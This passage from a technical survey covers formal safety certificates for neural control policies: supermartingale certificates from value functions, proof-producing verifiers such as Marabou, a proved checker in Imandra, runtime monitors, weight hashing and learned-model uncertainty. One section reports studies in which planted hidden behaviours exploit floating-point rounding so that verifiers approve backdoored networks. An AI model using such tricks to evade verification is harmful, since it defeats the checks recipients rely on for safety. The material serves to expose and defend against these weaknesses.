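Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, found that reinforcement learning already computes a suitable W if the reward is chosen suitably. Many learning algorithms estimate a value function V<sup>π</sup>(s), the total reward that policy π can expect from state s, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>. Value functions and supermartingales are both defined by a condition on their expected next value. But a supermartingale cannot rise in expectation, and the value usually rises as the policy approaches a reward, so Abate and colleagues subtract the value from its maximum.

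Let U be the set of states that are either in B or in a region where the system will never visit A or B again. The reward is 1 at every state in U and 0 elsewhere, so the highest possible value is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The theorem states that

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V<sup>π</sup>(s)

is a Streett supermartingale for (A, B), under three assumptions about the policy:

1. The system starts in a set I with probability 1 and never leaves it.
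2. From every state in I, it reaches U with probability 1.
3. From every state of I that is in A but not in B, the expected time to reach U is at most some fixed number H.

The proof is short. W can't be negative, because no value exceeds the maximum. Outside U the reward is 0, so a state's value is γ times its expected next value. The expected next value is therefore V<sup>π</sup>(s)/γ, which is larger than V<sup>π</sup>(s) as long as the system has some chance of reaching U, so W falls on average. In A, Assumption 3 ensures that the value is at least γ<sup>H</sup>, so W falls by at least (1 − γ)γ<sup>H−1</sup> on average. In the region without A or B, the system collects a reward of 1 forever, so the value is at its maximum and W stays at 0. In B, W can change in any way.

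One of their examples starts at x = 100, and each step halves x and adds a random disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. The system has to settle between −1 and 1 without falling below −1. It takes exactly seven steps to reach this range, whatever the disturbances. With γ = 0.9, W starts at 5.22 and then takes the values 4.69, 4.10, 3.44, 2.71, 1.90, 1 and 0. Each value is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, with one term for each remaining step, so W is a count of the remaining steps that gives later steps less weight.

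The region where neither A nor B will ever occur again depends on the policy, and computing it is usually unrealistic. Requirements such as returning to the depot avoid this problem, because A contains every state and the reward is 1 at the depot. For other cases, Abate and colleagues prove a second theorem with a different reward, positive in B, negative in the rest of A and zero elsewhere. The theorem applies discounting only at steps with a nonzero reward and assumes a limit H on the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B. The positive reward must also be large enough to outweigh the penalties. With γ = 0.99 and H = 7, a reward-to-penalty ratio of 10 to 1 is sufficient, but for H = 100 the formula requires about 176 to 1. Standard learning algorithms may behave differently under this discounting, and Abate and colleagues leave the practical consequences open.

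Both theorems assume that the policy already satisfies the requirement with probability 1. The certificate's validity doesn't depend on this assumption, because the checker tests the supermartingale conditions on W directly. The theorems give the producer a candidate for W, the exact value function, which is guaranteed to pass if the policy meets the assumptions. The producer still needs the set I, which neither theorem helps to find.

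The need for an exact value function is a large obstacle for neural networks, which only approximate one. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the first theorem guarantees a decrease of only about 0.0037 per step. An approximation is certain to pass only if its error stays below half of that, about 0.002, at every relevant state. Reinforcement learning seldom achieves this accuracy because it only needs values good enough to choose actions.

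The experiments avoid this difficulty. They use a 20-by-20 grid with walls, where a move succeeds with probability 2/3 and slips sideways with probability 1/3. Abate and colleagues chose eight temporal requirements and, for each, one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. They calculated the value functions exactly by solving linear equations, without any learning. Under both kinds of reward, all eight satisfying policies produced valid certificates, and the other eight failed the check. The model checker PRISM confirmed the results and calculated success probabilities between 2% and 83% for the failing policies. Model checkers can already answer such questions for a finite grid, so the theorems would be most useful for continuous states, where they have been proved but not yet tested.

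## Checking a certificate without trusting its producer

The producer of a neural policy usually runs a neural network verifier on the certificate, but the recipient has only the producer's word for the result. There are three ways to do better:

- The recipient reruns the verifier on the policy and the certificate.
- The verifier writes a log of its reasoning, and the recipient checks the log with a small separate program.
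- The recipient checks the log with a program that someone has proved correct in a proof assistant.

A recipient who reruns the verifier has to trust all of it. If the verifier logs its reasoning, the recipient can check each step with a small program, and a mistake in the reasoning will appear as a step that fails the check. The recipient then has to trust only the small program, and a proof that it is correct removes most of the remaining doubt.

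### Errors in verifiers, and networks that exploit them

If a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. A safety proof always depends on a report that no counterexample exists, and Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that such a report can't be checked this way.

Like model checkers, neural network verifiers have bugs and rounding errors. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 (2<sup>24</sup>) at this precision leaves it unchanged, so 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes out as 0. The answer is 1 with 64-bit numbers, or with 32-bit numbers if the computer does the subtraction first.

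In 2021, Zombori and colleagues showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that a malicious producer can exploit rounding errors in a verifier's optimization solver. They planted a hidden behaviour in a network so that these errors could conceal it, and the verifier approved the network when it should have rejected it.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found a second weakness that doesn't require any mistake by the verifier. They took a network that recognizes handwritten digits and added neurons that compute sums like the one above. If the result shows that the computer is using a certain precision or order of addition, the network gives wrong answers. This reduced its accuracy on the test images from 98.11% to 0.11%. One version failed on a graphics processor when given images one at a time, but worked normally on the same processor when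 given ten at a time.

They gave these networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, two of the methods behind α,β-CROWN. A verifier failed if it missed the planted behaviour.

| What sets off the planted behaviour | Configurations fooled |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 |
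| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 |
| Zombori and colleagues' network | 3 of 8 |

The three configurations that failed on Zombori and colleagues' network all use an optimization solver, and they failed because the verifier's own calculation went wrong. A log of the verifier's reasoning can expose such an error. In the other rows, the verifiers correctly bounded an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the computer runs a rounded version that can behave differently. Neither a log nor exact arithmetic in the verifier helps with that, so the recipient has to show that the proof applies to the program that actually runs.

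Szász and colleagues planted these behaviours, and the hardest version never activated in any of the eight computing environments they tried. Their results don't show how often an ordinary network has this problem. But a proof-carrying policy is meant to be safe to accept without trusting its producer, so the check has to withstand deliberate sabotage.

Developers of verifiers have started to test directly for wrong approvals. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included SoundnessBench, a set of problems from the α,β-CROWN team. Every problem has a counterexample, and some counterexamples are planted to be hard for the usual search methods to find. A verifier that reports "no counterexample" on any of these problems almost certainly has a bug. A verifier that passes all the tests may still have other bugs.

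### A proof as a tree of cases

Proving a whole verifier correct is nearly infeasible, because mature verifiers are complex libraries for several platforms. Isac and colleagues instead modified Marabou, the verifier behind the spacecraft docking certificates, to output a proof whenever it finds no counterexample.

Marabou searches for a counterexample by treating the network as a set of linear equations plus its ReLU units. If a unit's input can be positive or negative, Marabou may split the problem into two cases, one for each sign, and the unit is linear in both. The splits form a tree, and the search proves the claim when the linear equations at every leaf contradict each other. The proof records this tree, with a short certificate at each leaf.

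The policy with limited force from the section on Lyapunov functions is small enough to show a complete proof. The next state is

y = 1.1x − 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂ + 0.5,

where f₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and f₂ = ReLU(x − 1). Suppose the claim is that y is never above 2 if x lies between 0 and 2. The verifier assumes the opposite, that y exceeds 2 for some such x, and looks for a contradiction. The input of the first unit is always positive here, so f₁ = x + 1. The second unit needs a split.

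- If x is at least 1, then f₂ = x − 1, and the equations reduce to y = 1.1x − 0.5. Multiplying x ≤ 2 by 1.1 gives 1.1x ≤ 2.2, so 1.1x − 0.5 ≤ 1.7. This contradicts the assumption that y exceeds 2.
- If x is at most 1, then f₂ = 0, and the equations reduce to y = 0.6x, which is at most 0.6. This also contradicts the assumption.

The file doesn't contain this argument in words. Each leaf holds a Farkas vector, a list with one multiplier for each equation. For the leaf where x is at least 1, the equations with everything moved to the left-hand side are

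x + 1 − f₁ = 0,

x − 1 − f₂ = 0,

1.1x − 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂ + 0.5 − y = 0,

and the Farkas vector is (−0.5, 0.5, 1). If the checker multiplies the equations by these numbers and adds them up, f₁ and f₂ cancel, which leaves 1.1x − 0.5 − y = 0. With x at most 2 and y at least 2, the left-hand side is at most 2.2 − 0.5 − 2 = −0.3, so it can't be 0. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear systems, guarantees that a suitable list of multipliers exists whenever the equations and bounds have no common solution.

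The checker can test the multipliers using only multiplication, addition and comparison, although finding them takes a solver. At each split in the tree, it confirms that the two branches are the two phases of a ReLU unit in the network. At each leaf, it tests the Farkas vector against the equations and bounds that hold there. It doesn't have to choose splits or solve a system, and avoiding division makes its arithmetic more stable.

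Real verifiers also tighten the bounds on variables, often many thousands of times in one run. Storing a separate proof for every tightening would be wasteful, since many play no part in the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues keep two vectors per variable, which justify its current lower and upper bounds directly from the original bounds. Some tightenings follow from the shape of the ReLU function and have no Farkas vector. For example, if a unit's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5. The proof stores these tightenings as lemmas, and the checker accepts them only if they match one of a fixed list of rules.

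### How well Marabou's proofs hold up

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Marabou found no counterexample in 113 of the 180 cases. The proofs for these cases had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per proof. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time. Checking the proofs took 66.5% less time than solving, on average.

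The check failed at only 77 leaves, but these were spread over 16 of the 113 proofs, and a strict recipient would have to reject all 16. Isac and colleagues passed the 77 leaves to a slower solver with exact arithmetic, which confirmed each of them in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were correct despite the faulty proofs. If the slower solver also writes its own proofs, the same method can repair a proof by replacing the faulty leaf.

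Marabou simplifies a problem before it starts searching, and the proof log begins only after that step, so an error in the simplification would go unnoticed. Isac and colleagues also had to switch off several bound-tightening methods that their logging didn't yet support. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production still worked with only some of the verifier's features two years later.

Proof size is a more basic limit. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and so the proof size, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A general method that always gave short proofs would show that NP equals coNP, which most researchers expect to be false. Individual proofs can still be made smaller, which is the aim of *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025).

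### A checker with a proof of its own

Isac and colleagues' checker is an ordinary C++ program. It is much simpler than Marabou, but it too may have bugs, and it uses rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement that they proved correct. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the proof is about the same code that runs. It also calculates with exact numbers of any length.

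The theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree, no values of the variables satisfy the equations, bounds and ReLU conditions at its root. The proof has two main parts:

1. If a leaf passes, the linear problem at that leaf has no solution. Take the equation 1.1x − 0.5 − y = 0 from the example, and add 1.1 times (2 − x) and 1 times (y − 2), neither of which can be negative. For a real solution the total would be at least 0. But x and y cancel, and the total is −0.3.
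2. A split loses nothing. Any solution of the problem before the split is also a solution of one of the two cases after it.

Induction from the leaves to the root shows that the original problem has no solution. Desmartin and colleagues needed only one direction of Farkas' lemma, that a valid vector rules out a solution. The other direction, that such a vector exists whenever there is no solution, matters to the producer, who has to find one.

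The checker was timed on two sets of problems with small networks, and only on proofs below 5 megabytes. One network predicts collisions between two vehicles on curved paths, and the others control a robot. The times are averages per problem.

| Problems | ReLU units | Proofs | Marabou's own run (seconds) | C++ checker (seconds) | Imandra checker (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
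| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker was roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ one on the first set and 900 times slower on the second. It also took more than four times as long as Marabou had needed to solve the problem, whereas checking Necula and Lee's packet filters was much faster than proving them safe. Since the recipient could rerun Marabou in less time, the only reason to use the Imandra checker is that its answer is more trustworthy. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that most of the delay comes from exact arithmetic and the simple list structures that make the program easy to prove correct. Better data structures may remove much of it.

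The proof of correctness has gaps that matter in practice. The Imandra checker can process the lemmas about ReLU bounds, which are essential for larger networks, but Desmartin and colleagues haven't proved that part of the program correct, and they switched the lemmas off for the tests. The checker handles ReLU units, and other piecewise linear functions should be fairly easy to add. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid are harder because Marabou produces no proofs for them. Like the Isabelle proof for Storm's certificates, the theorem also doesn't cover the initial translation, which here turns the network file and the safety property into the equations at the root of the tree.

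### Certificates that still lack a proved checker

Chatterjee and colleagues built an Isabelle checker for certificates about finite models. Another checker, in Imandra, covers Marabou's proofs about ReLU networks, and Komendantskaya describes it as the first of its kind for neural networks. Most certificates for neural policies fall outside the scope of both checkers.

The largest group is the Lyapunov and barrier functions verified by α,β-CROWN. The recipient normally has to rerun α,β-CROWN or trust the producer's run. In principle, the verifier could log the straight lines it used to bound each nonlinear operation in each box of states. A checker would then confirm that the lines are valid bounds and repeat the substitution in exact arithmetic. For the policy with limited force, this would mean checking two boxes with a few lines of algebra. For Shi and colleagues' lidar quadrotor, the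 verifier processed 2.7 billion boxes. Even at a thousand boxes per second, a checker that has been proved correct would need about a month to check them.

A developer can also prove a verifier itself correct if it is simple enough. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a formally verified certifier for robustness. But this kind of robustness is a property of single runs of a network, not of the closed loop.

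Continuous supermartingales are further from having a proved checker. The verifier for Žikelić and colleagues' certificates computes expected values over random disturbances at each grid point and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. A proved checker would have to do both with guaranteed rounding. Its correctness proof would also need a formal version of Ville's inequality or a similar theorem, which requires measure theory in a proof assistant. Komendantskaya expects this to be an obstacle for the newer verifiers of probabilistic and dynamic guarantees, and suggests starting with the probability libraries of the proof assistant Rocq. But the theorem would have to be proved only once, and could then be reused for every later certificate of the same type.

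### Checking during operation

A recipient who can't check a certificate for every state in advance can still check it while the policy is running, for the states the system could soon reach. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that does this. At each time step, the monitor observes the current state and computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a chosen period. It then verifies the certificate's conditions in that region only. If they fail anywhere in the region, the monitor raises a warning, and a backup controller can take over.

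This is attractive because a run visits very few of the possible states. With six state variables, a grid with 100 points per side has 10<sup>12</sup> points, but a single path through it needs on the order of a hundred.

Each check must cover enough future time to allow for how long checking takes. Let ε be the interval between observations and h the time the backup controller needs to act. If each check takes less than ε, a check that starts at time t finishes before t + ε, and the next one finishes before t + 2ε. The backup controller may then need until t + 2ε + h to act, so the first check has to cover the period up to that time. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor meeting these requirements always warns in time, provided that the predicted region contains every reachable state.

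They tested the monitor on a satellite approaching another in orbit. The state has six variables, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. Each certificate was a barrier function represented by a ReLU network, which is linear within each region where the same units are active. The monitor searches for such regions along the boundary of the certified set and checks the conditions there with linear inequalities. The table compares a full check in advance with the monitor. The last two columns show how many of the 323 runs from random starting states produced a warning, for predictions 4 and 20 seconds ahead.

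| Hidden layers × units | Full check in advance | Time for full check | Warnings, 4 seconds ahead | Warnings, 20 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | valid | 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 8 | valid | 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 × 16 | no answer | over 2 h | 5 | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | invalid | 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 0.1 seconds available. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, which an average doesn't establish. Henzinger and colleagues caution that the monitor's load rises when the system nears the boundary of the certified set, which is also where a warning is most urgent.

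A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the predicted region, not necessarily that the satellite was going to leave the safe region. Predicting further ahead leaves more time to react, but it enlarges the predicted region and so makes false alarms more likely. An incorrect certificate can also be good enough for a run that avoids the places where the certificate fails.

The monitor treats the policy as a black box and uses only the known limits on its actions, so it doesn't matter whether the running network is the one the producer trained. But the recipient gives up the main benefit of a proof-carrying policy, which is knowing before deployment that the system is safe. If the monitor detects during operation that the certificate has failed, safety then depends on the backup controller. The monitor also predicts with the same model as a proof made before deployment, so an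 error in the model affects both.

### Tying the certificate to the policy that runs

Necula and Lee's kernel checked the same binary that it then ran. But several parties may handle a policy after the check, and software may convert it to another format, so the recipient needs evidence that the proof still applies.

The simplest safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. The certificate contains the hash of the weights, and the machine compares it with the hash of the weights it has loaded. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) does this for language models with up to about three billion parameters. Each certificate covers one block of layers and contains error measurements and hashes of the weights, and a small program recomputes both. Andric stresses that these certificates summarize measurements on a particular set of prompts and aren't proofs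 about all inputs. The hashing would work just as well with a proof.

His experiments also show that two programs with the same weights, and so the same hash, can compute noticeably different things. He copied the weights of each block exactly into a second, simpler program, so any difference between the two came from the way they calculate. For one block of GPT-2, the average difference was about 0.0000002. For the whole of TinyLlama, a larger model, the internal values differed by 0.38 on average per layer and by about 2 in the worst layer, although the accuracy of the model's predictions hardly changed.

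The gap matters less if the certificate has a margin. For the policy with limited force, repeated pushes of up to 0.1 can't drive the state out of the range from −4 to 4. The next state is 1.1x + u, so an error in the action has the same effect as a push. The policy therefore still keeps the state within this range if rounding changes its action by at most 0.1, although the state may settle near the target instead of exactly on it. The same reasoning applies when an engineer compresses the network to make it faster, by storing the weights with fewer digits or removing some of them. The compressed network is a different policy, and testing it on samples isn't enough. It needs either a new check or a proof that its actions differ from the original's by no more than the margin at every state in the region.

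The spacecraft certificates have practically no margin, because the decrease they require per step is smaller than the gap between 1 and the next larger 32-bit floating-point number.

A stricter approach is to verify the program instead of the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) extracts a network as plain C code and checks it with general software verifiers, which model the rounding of every operation. This works in principle, but existing tools can't yet handle networks of realistic size and need better support for mathematical library functions. The engineer would also still have to trust the C compiler, unless it has its own correctness proof.

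Szász and colleagues consider the problem manageable if the computer always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order and rounding rules. Finding the worst case over all possible orders is probably intractable. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. Large models run on parallel hardware that may change the order between runs, but the certified policies in the preceding sections have only two to a few hundred units, so a single processor core could easily run them in a fixed order.

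If the producer wants to keep the weights secret, the recipient can't run the checker on them. The producer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The producer would publish a fingerprint of the weights, then prove that the checker accepts the certificate for the weights with that fingerprint. During operation, the producer would also have to prove that each action came from the same weights, or the recipient would have to rely on secure hardware. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the program, and the amount grows with the number of calculation steps, so a checker that only multiplies and adds suits this method better than a verifier that searches. These proofs usually work with whole numbers, so the producer should certify a version of the policy that already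 uses fixed-point arithmetic.

### What remains in the trusted base

Even with a complete proof log, a proved checker and matching hashes, the recipient still relies on the following:

- the formal world model, including its limits on disturbances and on the policy's actions
- the specification, including the starting states and the definition of an unsafe state
- the translation of the model, the specification and the network file into the formulas that the checker reads
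- the theorem that a certificate of this type implies safety, if no proof assistant has checked it
- the proof assistant that verified the checker, and the compiler and processor that run it
- the arithmetic of the running policy, including its precision, its order of operations and the compiled code
- the sensors that supply the state, and the code that converts their readings into the network's inputs and its outputs into physical actions

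## Where the model comes from and what a proof is worth when it is wrong

No checker can test whether the world model matches the real world, and how far a recipient can rely on the model depends on where it came from.

### One failed brake

From d = 3 and v = 3, the braking car can just stop at the wall if it brakes at every step. Suppose the first braking command has no effect. The speed stays at 3 and the distance falls to 0. The brakes work at the next step, but the car still moves 2 units and crashes. The proof was valid and the checker correctly accepted it, because brakes never fail in the model.

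An engineer who expects failures can add them to the model. A failed command at speed u costs u extra units of distance, so a failure does the most harm at the first step, when the car is fastest. If at most one command can fail, braking is safe only from

d ≥ v(v−1)/2 + v = v(v+1)/2,

which is 6 at v = 3. For k possible failures the threshold is v(v−1)/2 + kv, and the thresholds for holding speed and accelerating rise with it. At v = 3 they are:

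| Failures the model allows | Distance needed to brake | To hold speed | To accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 22 |

A model that allows more possible behaviors makes the proof hold in more situations, but the policy has to be more cautious in all of them, including those where the brakes never fail. If the model allows any number of brake commands to fail, no distance is enough for a moving car, and the only policy that can be proved safe is to stay parked.

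The engineer can also model failures as random. If each command fails independently with a probability of 1%, a car starting from d = 3 and v = 3 avoids a crash only if three commands in a row work, so the crash probability is about 3%. From d = 6 at the same speed, a crash requires at least two failures, and the probability is about 0.04%. Both figures depend on the 1% failure rate and on failures being independent. If the brake line is frozen, one failure makes the next far more likely, and the extra 3 units of distance may hardly help.

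### Four sources of models

Models based on physical laws use equations of motion, usually with symbols rather than fixed numbers for quantities such as the braking rate. The certificate then covers every vehicle and road that fits the equations. When such a model is wrong, it is usually because the engineer left something out, such as a slope or worn brake pads, rather than because the laws are wrong.

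An engineered simulator is a program, so a verifier that can analyse its update rule can prove a policy safe in it. The proof applies to the simulator, including shortcuts such as fixed time steps. Many simulators are too complicated for a verifier to analyse. Yang and colleagues treat MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, as a black box and learn a simpler model of it.

A certificate based on a discrete abstraction covers every system whose behaviour the abstraction includes. Someone still has to confirm that the real system stays within the abstraction's limits, which is easy for a water tank with a pipe of known width and hard for street traffic.

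The fourth source is data. A certificate for a learned model proves a property of that model. A separate statistical argument, with its own assumptions, must connect the model to the process that produced the data.

### Several candidate models

An engineer who isn't sure which model is correct may be able to list several candidates. Fulton and Platzer, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), start from a finite list of models, each with a KeYmaera X proof and the monitors from their earlier method. The learner may take an action only if it is safe under every model still on the list. After each step, the program removes the models that don't fit what happened. As the list gets shorter, the learner has more actions to choose from.

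Suppose there are three candidate models of the car's road: dry, icy with brakes that work only at odd steps, and icy with brakes that work only at even steps. If the road is icy and the next brake command fails, stopping from speed v takes v² units, so at v = 3 the car must keep a distance of 9 units instead of the 3 it needs on a dry road. Once two brake commands in a row have worked, neither icy model fits, and the dry threshold applies.

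The safety theorem holds if one model on the original list is accurate. That model always fits the observations, so it never leaves the list, and every action the learner takes is safe under it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a road that freezes after the learner has removed the icy models. The dry model would then fail too, leaving the list empty. In the published algorithm, an action is available if every remaining model permits it. With no models left, every action meets this condition, so all restrictions disappear, as they did in Justified Speculative Control when its single model failed.

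Fulton and Platzer also give a version that experiments by taking, with a chosen probability, a safe action that will distinguish between two models. If such an action exists in every state, this version eventually removes each wrong model with probability 1.

They produce the list with what they call verification-preserving model updates. Each update changes the equations, the controller and the proof together, so the new model comes with a valid proof. One update adds a disturbance to the motion, and another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. A third searches for linear equations that fit data from earlier runs and derives a safe controller.

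The method was tested on cruise control, with an unknown factor that scaled the follower's acceleration. The factor changed between episodes but not within one. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes, while Justified Speculative Control had 204. It also earned more reward. The true factor was always on the list of candidates, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the list is incomplete. The test program was a research prototype, with monitors translated into Python by hand.

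### Shields that adapt to measurements

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, by Feng, Zhu and colleagues, replaces the finite list with a continuous range. Its KeYmaera X proof keeps the bounds on unknown quantities as symbols, so it covers all values of those bounds. During operation, the shield measures the unknown quantities and tightens the bounds, which lets it permit more actions. The only extra requirement is that tightening the bounds never makes a safe state unsafe.

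Their main example is a train that must stop before a certain point on a track of unknown slope. Suppose the train travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared on level track, and a steady downhill slope might reduce the braking rate by up to 0.5. Without measurements, the shield must allow for a braking rate of 0.5 and a stopping distance of 30²/(2 × 0.5) = 900 metres.

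Suppose a sensor measures the effect of the slope with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.1. To keep the risk of error to one in a million, the shield has to add 4.75 standard deviations to a measurement. If a single measurement gives 0, the slope may still reduce the train's braking deceleration by 0.475, and the stopping distance is 857 metres. If 25 measurements average 0, the margin is a fifth as large, and the stopping distance falls to 497 metres, compared with the 450 metres the train needs on level track.

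When the slope varies along the track, older measurements are less reliable. Feng and colleagues assume that the slope's effect changes by at most k per metre, so a measurement taken 100 metres back needs an extra margin of 100k. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise but includes more distant ones. A learned component sets their weights and determines when they are used.

That component could make the bound too optimistic, for example by taking 20 measurements and keeping only the most favourable. The shield therefore hides the measured values from it and never uses a measurement in more than one control cycle. The shield also keeps a safety budget, the total probability of error that the operator accepts. Each new bound uses part of this budget. When it runs out, the shield keeps working with the existing bounds.

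The theorem guarantees that a run stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the budget. It requires what Feng and colleagues call a compatible environment, meaning that the equations allow every transition that really occurs and the measurement noise has the stated distribution.

In the experiments, shielded learners never crashed. The table compares average reward with an adaptive shield, a shield that doesn't use measurements, and no shield. The last column gives the average number of crashes during training without a shield.

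| Task | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, no shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 7.0 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 110.7 |
| Train, irregular tracks, precise sensor | 9.1 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 102.7 |
| Train, smooth tracks, noisy sensor | 9.1 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 94.3 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 4.2 | −5.0 | 3.9 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 6.6 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 987.0 |

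Adaptation recovers most of the reward lost with a fixed shield. The robot with the fixed shield couldn't learn the task because it could never prove where the bridge was. The risk budget was 10⁻³ for the single hill and 10⁻⁷ per episode elsewhere, so the total risk over 10,000 of those episodes is at most 0.1%.

Shielding added at most 15% to the running time. It makes more work for the designer, since the four case studies behind the five settings needed 32 separate proofs. Of these, 27 were automatic or nearly so, and an experienced user could do each of the others in under an hour. The environments were built to satisfy the compatibility assumption, so the absence of crashes is evidence for the theorem and the software, not for the assumption.

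### CAROL and the error of a learned model

In Feng and colleagues' method, a designer writes the model's equations and leaves only some quantities unspecified. CAROL, Yang and colleagues' method for certifying reward under distorted observations, learns the whole model, and its certificates depend on that model just as a safety certificate would.

Training alternates between the model and the policy:

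1. Collect transitions from the environment and fit a neural network model to them.
2. Run the policy in the model with boxes in place of single states. At each step, compute a box of observations the adversary could produce, a box of possible actions, and a box of next states.
3. Widen the box of next states by a margin ε<sub>E</sub> on every side to allow for errors in the model.
4. Add up the lowest reward in each box. If the total is too far below the ordinary reward, adjust the policy to reduce the gap.

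The randomness in the environment and the policy must not depend on the state, so that the program can draw the random values first and then compute boxes for those values. It repeats this from N random starting states and averages the results.

The theorem bounds the true expected reward R under the worst permitted adversary. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(Nδ)) − (1 − (1 − δ<sub>E</sub>)<sup>T</sup>)·C.

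R̂ is the average computed from the boxes, and Var is the variance of the individual results. The second term accounts for sampling error. For 25 starting states and 95% confidence, it is about 0.9 standard deviations. The last term accounts for cases where the model's error exceeds the margin ε<sub>E</sub>. δ<sub>E</sub> is the probability of that happening, T is the number of steps, and C is an upper limit on the damage, which also grows with T.

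In the experiments, δ<sub>E</sub> was 0.1, so the factor in front of C is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, over 10 steps and 0.88 over 20. The theorem therefore subtracts most of the worst possible damage, which could easily make the bound useless. Yang and colleagues' charts of certified reward show R̂ without the two subtractions.

Applying the proof to the real environment requires assuming that suitable values of ε<sub>E</sub> and δ<sub>E</sub> exist for all states and actions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the error over the whole space is very difficult, so they estimate it from states visited by a collection of random policies. A trained policy may reach quite different states, where the model could be much less accurate.

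CAROL was tested on four simulated walking and running robots. During training, the adversary could shift each observation by 0.05 or 0.075, depending on the robot. The certificates allowed shifts of only 1/255, about 0.004, because the boxes grow so fast. If a system amplifies errors by 10% per step, a margin of 0.1 added at each step grows to a total of 5.7 after 20 steps. The certified reward was no longer good at 10 steps for the four-legged robot, and at 20 steps for the two-legged "half cheetah". Ordinary episodes of these tasks last up to 1,000 steps.

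CAROL's practical results are better than its guarantees. Under a standard attack, the four-legged robot's reward fell from 5,697 to 5,362 with CAROL, and from 4,052 to 406 with the ordinary learning method on which CAROL is based. The training evidently made the policy more robust, and this result does not depend on the assumption about the model. Computing with boxes about doubled the time per training step.

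### Intervals from test data

For models with finitely many states, the statistics are simpler. Suppose an engineer tests the car's brakes 300 times and they never fail. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. By the earlier calculation, the crash probability from d = 3 and v = 3 is then at most about 3%, with the same confidence.

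The 3% in this statement is the chance of a crash if the failure rate is as high as 1%, and the 5% is the chance that a series of tests misleads the engineer.

An interval model contains such a range for every transition. Bacci and Parker's interval models had ranges because they grouped many states together, whereas here the ranges come from limited data. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) states that if the learned ranges contain the true process with probability at least 1 − β, then with at least that probability the policy does no worse in any state than its computed worst-case value. The calculation itself is deductive, so the only statistical uncertainty is whether the ranges contain the true process.

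*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields from learned intervals and proves them sound for the unknown process. It also points out that samples can't prove a transition impossible. After 300 brake tests without a failure, the failure rate may still be 0.5%, and over an unlimited run even a tiny rate makes a failure certain. One remedy is to assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible. The other is to assume that every possible transition has at least a known probability p<sub>min</sub>. If p<sub>min</sub> is 1%, the 300 tests show with 95% confidence that brake failure is impossible.

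All the ranges have to hold at once, so each must be wider. A model with 1,000 states and 4 actions has up to 4 million possible transitions. If the engineer divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, 300 tests without a failure prove only that the failure rate is below 5.9%, not 1%. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, get much tighter models by using connections between the transitions. If the brakes have the same failure rate at ten different speeds, for example, 300 tests at each speed amount to 3,000 tests of that rate. But the connection is a further assumption, and brakes may well fail more often at high speed.

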